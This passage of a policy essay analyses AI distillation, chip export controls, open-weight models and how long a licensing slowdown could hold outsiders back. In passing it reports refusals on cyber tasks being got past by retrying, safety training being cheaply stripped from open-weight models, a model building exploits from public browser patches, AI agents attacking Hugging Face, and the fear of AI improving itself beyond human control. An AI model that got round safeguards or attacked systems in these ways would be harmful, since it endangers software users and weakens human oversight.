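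Distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, lets a developer enter the market without repeating all of the leaders' research. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026) describes a 2024 project in which researchers in Shanghai turned about 5,000 selected answers from OpenAI's o1 into 10,750 training examples in two languages for an Alibaba model. A developer pays for each answer once and can reuse it indefinitely, so even a large price rise would do little to discourage distillation.

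In a joint advisory in September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and three other Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. According to the agencies, the companies extracted billions of tokens and used intermediaries called "transfer stations" to get around bans on Chinese users. The agencies also said that Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on data from Claude Fable 5, and that distillation was the core of the companies' strategy.

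China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusations groundless the next day. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a spokesperson said distillation was a common practice that American companies also use, including on Chinese models. The spokesperson accused the United States of trying to keep a monopoly on computing power and threatened "resolute countermeasures" if it acted against Chinese companies.

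The two governments disagree more about whether distillation is legitimate than about whether it happens. AsiaOne notes that it is not illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of use. An American official called distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one of several factors, along with better engineering and data.

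The agencies say DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Epoch AI dates those models to August and September 2025. The error is a reason not to rely on the advisory alone to judge how much distillation matters, though it doesn't undermine the whole accusation.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) tries to estimate whether companies with about a tenth of the leaders' computing power could keep up. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), combined. Distillation, which trains a model on another model's outputs, might let such companies get several times more out of their compute, but probably not ten times. It works less well when the model being trained is much smaller than the one it copies, and developers still need a lot of trial-and-error training to teach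 a model to reason across many kinds of task. The evidence is thin, as the article acknowledges, because measured savings vary enormously between tests.

Distillation also helps a company catch up more than get ahead. Once an outsider's model is as good as the best one on sale, the outsider has no better model to copy and has to make its own discoveries.

Collusion could make it harder for outsiders to copy frontier models through distillation. If several companies have comparable models, outsiders need access to only one, so a company that restricts its own model achieves little. Just Security suggests that American companies could agree to offer their strongest models only to trusted partners at first, though a court might treat this as an agreement to restrict output. The agreement would delay copying, but ordinary customers couldn't buy the best models in the meantime, and some would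 turn to the outsiders.

### What could keep each kind of outsider out

An unlicensed company in a country with licensing is the easiest to stop. To train a frontier model, it needs thousands of advanced chips in one place, and the government can forbid chip sellers and cloud companies to supply them. Critics who say that licensing is meant to exclude rivals have this kind of company in mind. But the company could still train smaller models below the licence's compute threshold, and these improve quickly. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the frontier's performance within a year. The company could also sell services based on a foreign open-weight model unless the law restricted that separately.

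Licences have no force over a developer in a country that hasn't joined the agreement, so governments would have to rely on security and on controlling access to chips. Export controls have limited Chinese companies' computing power, but Epoch AI points out that these companies can smuggle chips or rent them through foreign cloud services. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department tried to stop them from renting chips this way. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes a rule on chip sales to third-party data centres, which extends licence requirements to five more countries. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the rules also restrict remote access to chips and servers.

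Before that rule, Epoch AI thought the gap was unlikely to narrow much for two or three years, because China would struggle to expand its own chip production that fast. After that, the outcome was much less certain. Chip controls may therefore last long enough to support a short slowdown, but they are a doubtful basis for a permanent cartel.

Chip controls also can't prevent theft. A developer that stole a frontier model's weights would need chips to run the model but not to train it. Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that models in private companies' data centres are easier to steal than nuclear secrets in government facilities. Good security would prevent this theft and could slow distillation, for example by detecting accounts that send suspiciously many queries.

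An open-weight model that is already public is the hardest to stop. A licence could forbid licensees to publish their own weights, and a treaty could forbid it elsewhere, but neither could recall copies already downloaded. Chip controls would make it harder to serve a large model to millions of customers, but not to run it for a few. Security would not help because the developer has given the model away.

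Governments could instead persuade developers to stop publishing their models, and some might stop anyway for commercial reasons. Epoch AI noted in April that Alibaba seemed to be moving towards closed releases, and that Meta had backed away from open ones before saying that it would "eventually" offer them again. If licensees charged high prices, that could encourage more developers to close their models, since a developer with a strong model would earn more by selling access than by giving the model away. Such a developer would still be outside the agreement, but it could monitor its users and withdraw the model if something went wrong.

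### Whether outsiders would be less careful

People who want to keep outsiders away from the frontier argue that outsiders would take fewer precautions. There is good evidence of this for open-weight models. AISI found that safeguards hardly interfered with its cyber tests. DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but a few more attempts got around the refusals. Just Security adds that distilled models don't reliably inherit the original model's safeguards, and that users can cheaply remove an open-weight model's safety training. The White House's voluntary framework reportedly didn't cover open-weight models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

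A model can also be dangerous while it is months behind the frontier. Epoch AI reported in October that Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3 could build working attacks from Firefox security fixes that were public but hadn't yet reached users. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Keeping outsiders behind the frontier only postpones this kind of misuse until their models are good enough for it.

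Supporters of open models reply that defenders get the same tools as attackers. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it. A critic quoted by The Next Web doubts that this balances out, because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital can't. A lead would help if companies let defenders work with a new model several months before outsiders had an equivalent, and if defenders used that time to repair some of the weaknesses in their systems.

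Amodei worries most about AI systems that improve themselves beyond human control. This danger is different because it is most likely to arise at the frontier, so an outsider would add to it mainly by reaching the frontier or by frightening the licensees into speeding up again.

### How large a lead a slowdown would use up

If licensees slowed to half their former pace while an outsider kept its own, they would make six months' worth of progress in a year and the outsider would make twelve, so their lead would shrink by six months. The three-month lead that Raschka found would last six months, and a seven-month lead would last 14 months. To gain the extra year of safety research that Amodei hopes for, licensees would need a twelve-month lead, or an outsider that also slowed down. Neither the general nor the cyber comparisons from late 2026 show a lead that long, although unreleased models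 might make the lead longer.

Outsiders would probably slow down somewhat, though perhaps only after catching up. Arbel and Tokson argue that a fast leader speeds up its followers. OpenAI revealed little about its methods when it released o1 in September 2024, but the release showed competitors that spending more computation on reasoning worked. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model four months later. If the leaders released such breakthroughs less often, outsiders would have fewer to imitate. In Gan's model, publishing all findings removes the incentive to race, but full publication would also give outsiders the most help.

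Whether an outsider could then overtake the licensees depends on how much research it could do alone, which can be roughly estimated from Gan's figures. An outsider with a tenth of a licensee's compute that spent half of it on capability research would be using the equivalent of 5% of the licensee's compute. The licensee itself spends 7.7% on capability research under the common rule that adds at most 12 months, so a tenfold advantage in compute would be just enough to keep it ahead. It would no longer be enough if copying made the outsider's compute twice as productive.

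The common rule with no deadline, which reduced the risk of catastrophe to 6%, would need far tighter limits on outsiders' compute. Under that rule, each licensee uses only 0.06% of its compute for capability research, so the same outsider would use about 80 times as much as a licensee. To bring the outsider down to the licensee's level, governments would have to limit it to about one eight-hundredth of a licensee's compute. No current export control is nearly that strict. The deepest slowdown would therefore require the other countries' agreement, whatever the licensees charged.

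The leaders could also lose one of their advantages in a slowdown. Epoch AI expects that companies with the best AI will increasingly use it to speed up their own research, which could widen their lead even if their share of the world's chips stayed the same. Amodei's proposed waiting period is meant to delay this use, so licensees couldn't count on their lead growing while they waited.

Arbel and Tokson conclude that leads in AI are temporary and that the United States should stop treating the competition as a race. They admit that some leads last for decades, such as those in stealth aircraft and the machines that print advanced chips, because the factories and know-how behind them are hard to copy. A lead based on chips should therefore last longer than one based on ideas. This supports using export controls to buy time, but it doesn't show that whoever is ahead when an agreement starts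 will stay ahead.

### Whether outsiders could keep prices down safely

Outsiders might also be useful, because they could stop licensees from overcharging without building the most dangerous systems themselves. In the pricing example, they sell only five subscriptions, but competition from them lowers the price from $60 to $45. Customers with routine work, such as summarising documents, would get most of this benefit because an older model does the job nearly as well.

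For this to work, the licensees' lead has to be short enough that outsiders' models can compete but long enough that those models aren't dangerous. No fixed lead can meet both conditions for long, because outsiders who stay six months behind an advancing frontier reach any given level of danger six months after the licensees do.

Governments would instead need to set a ceiling on what outsiders could build and let anyone compete below it. A compute threshold does this for domestic companies, but governments would have to lower it as training methods improved, because developers would then need less compute to reach the dangerous level. Foreign developers would have to accept the ceiling too, or be unable to get the chips to exceed it. Even then, outsiders would hold down prices only for work that models below the ceiling could do, and customers who needed a frontier model would still have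 to pay whatever the licensees charged.
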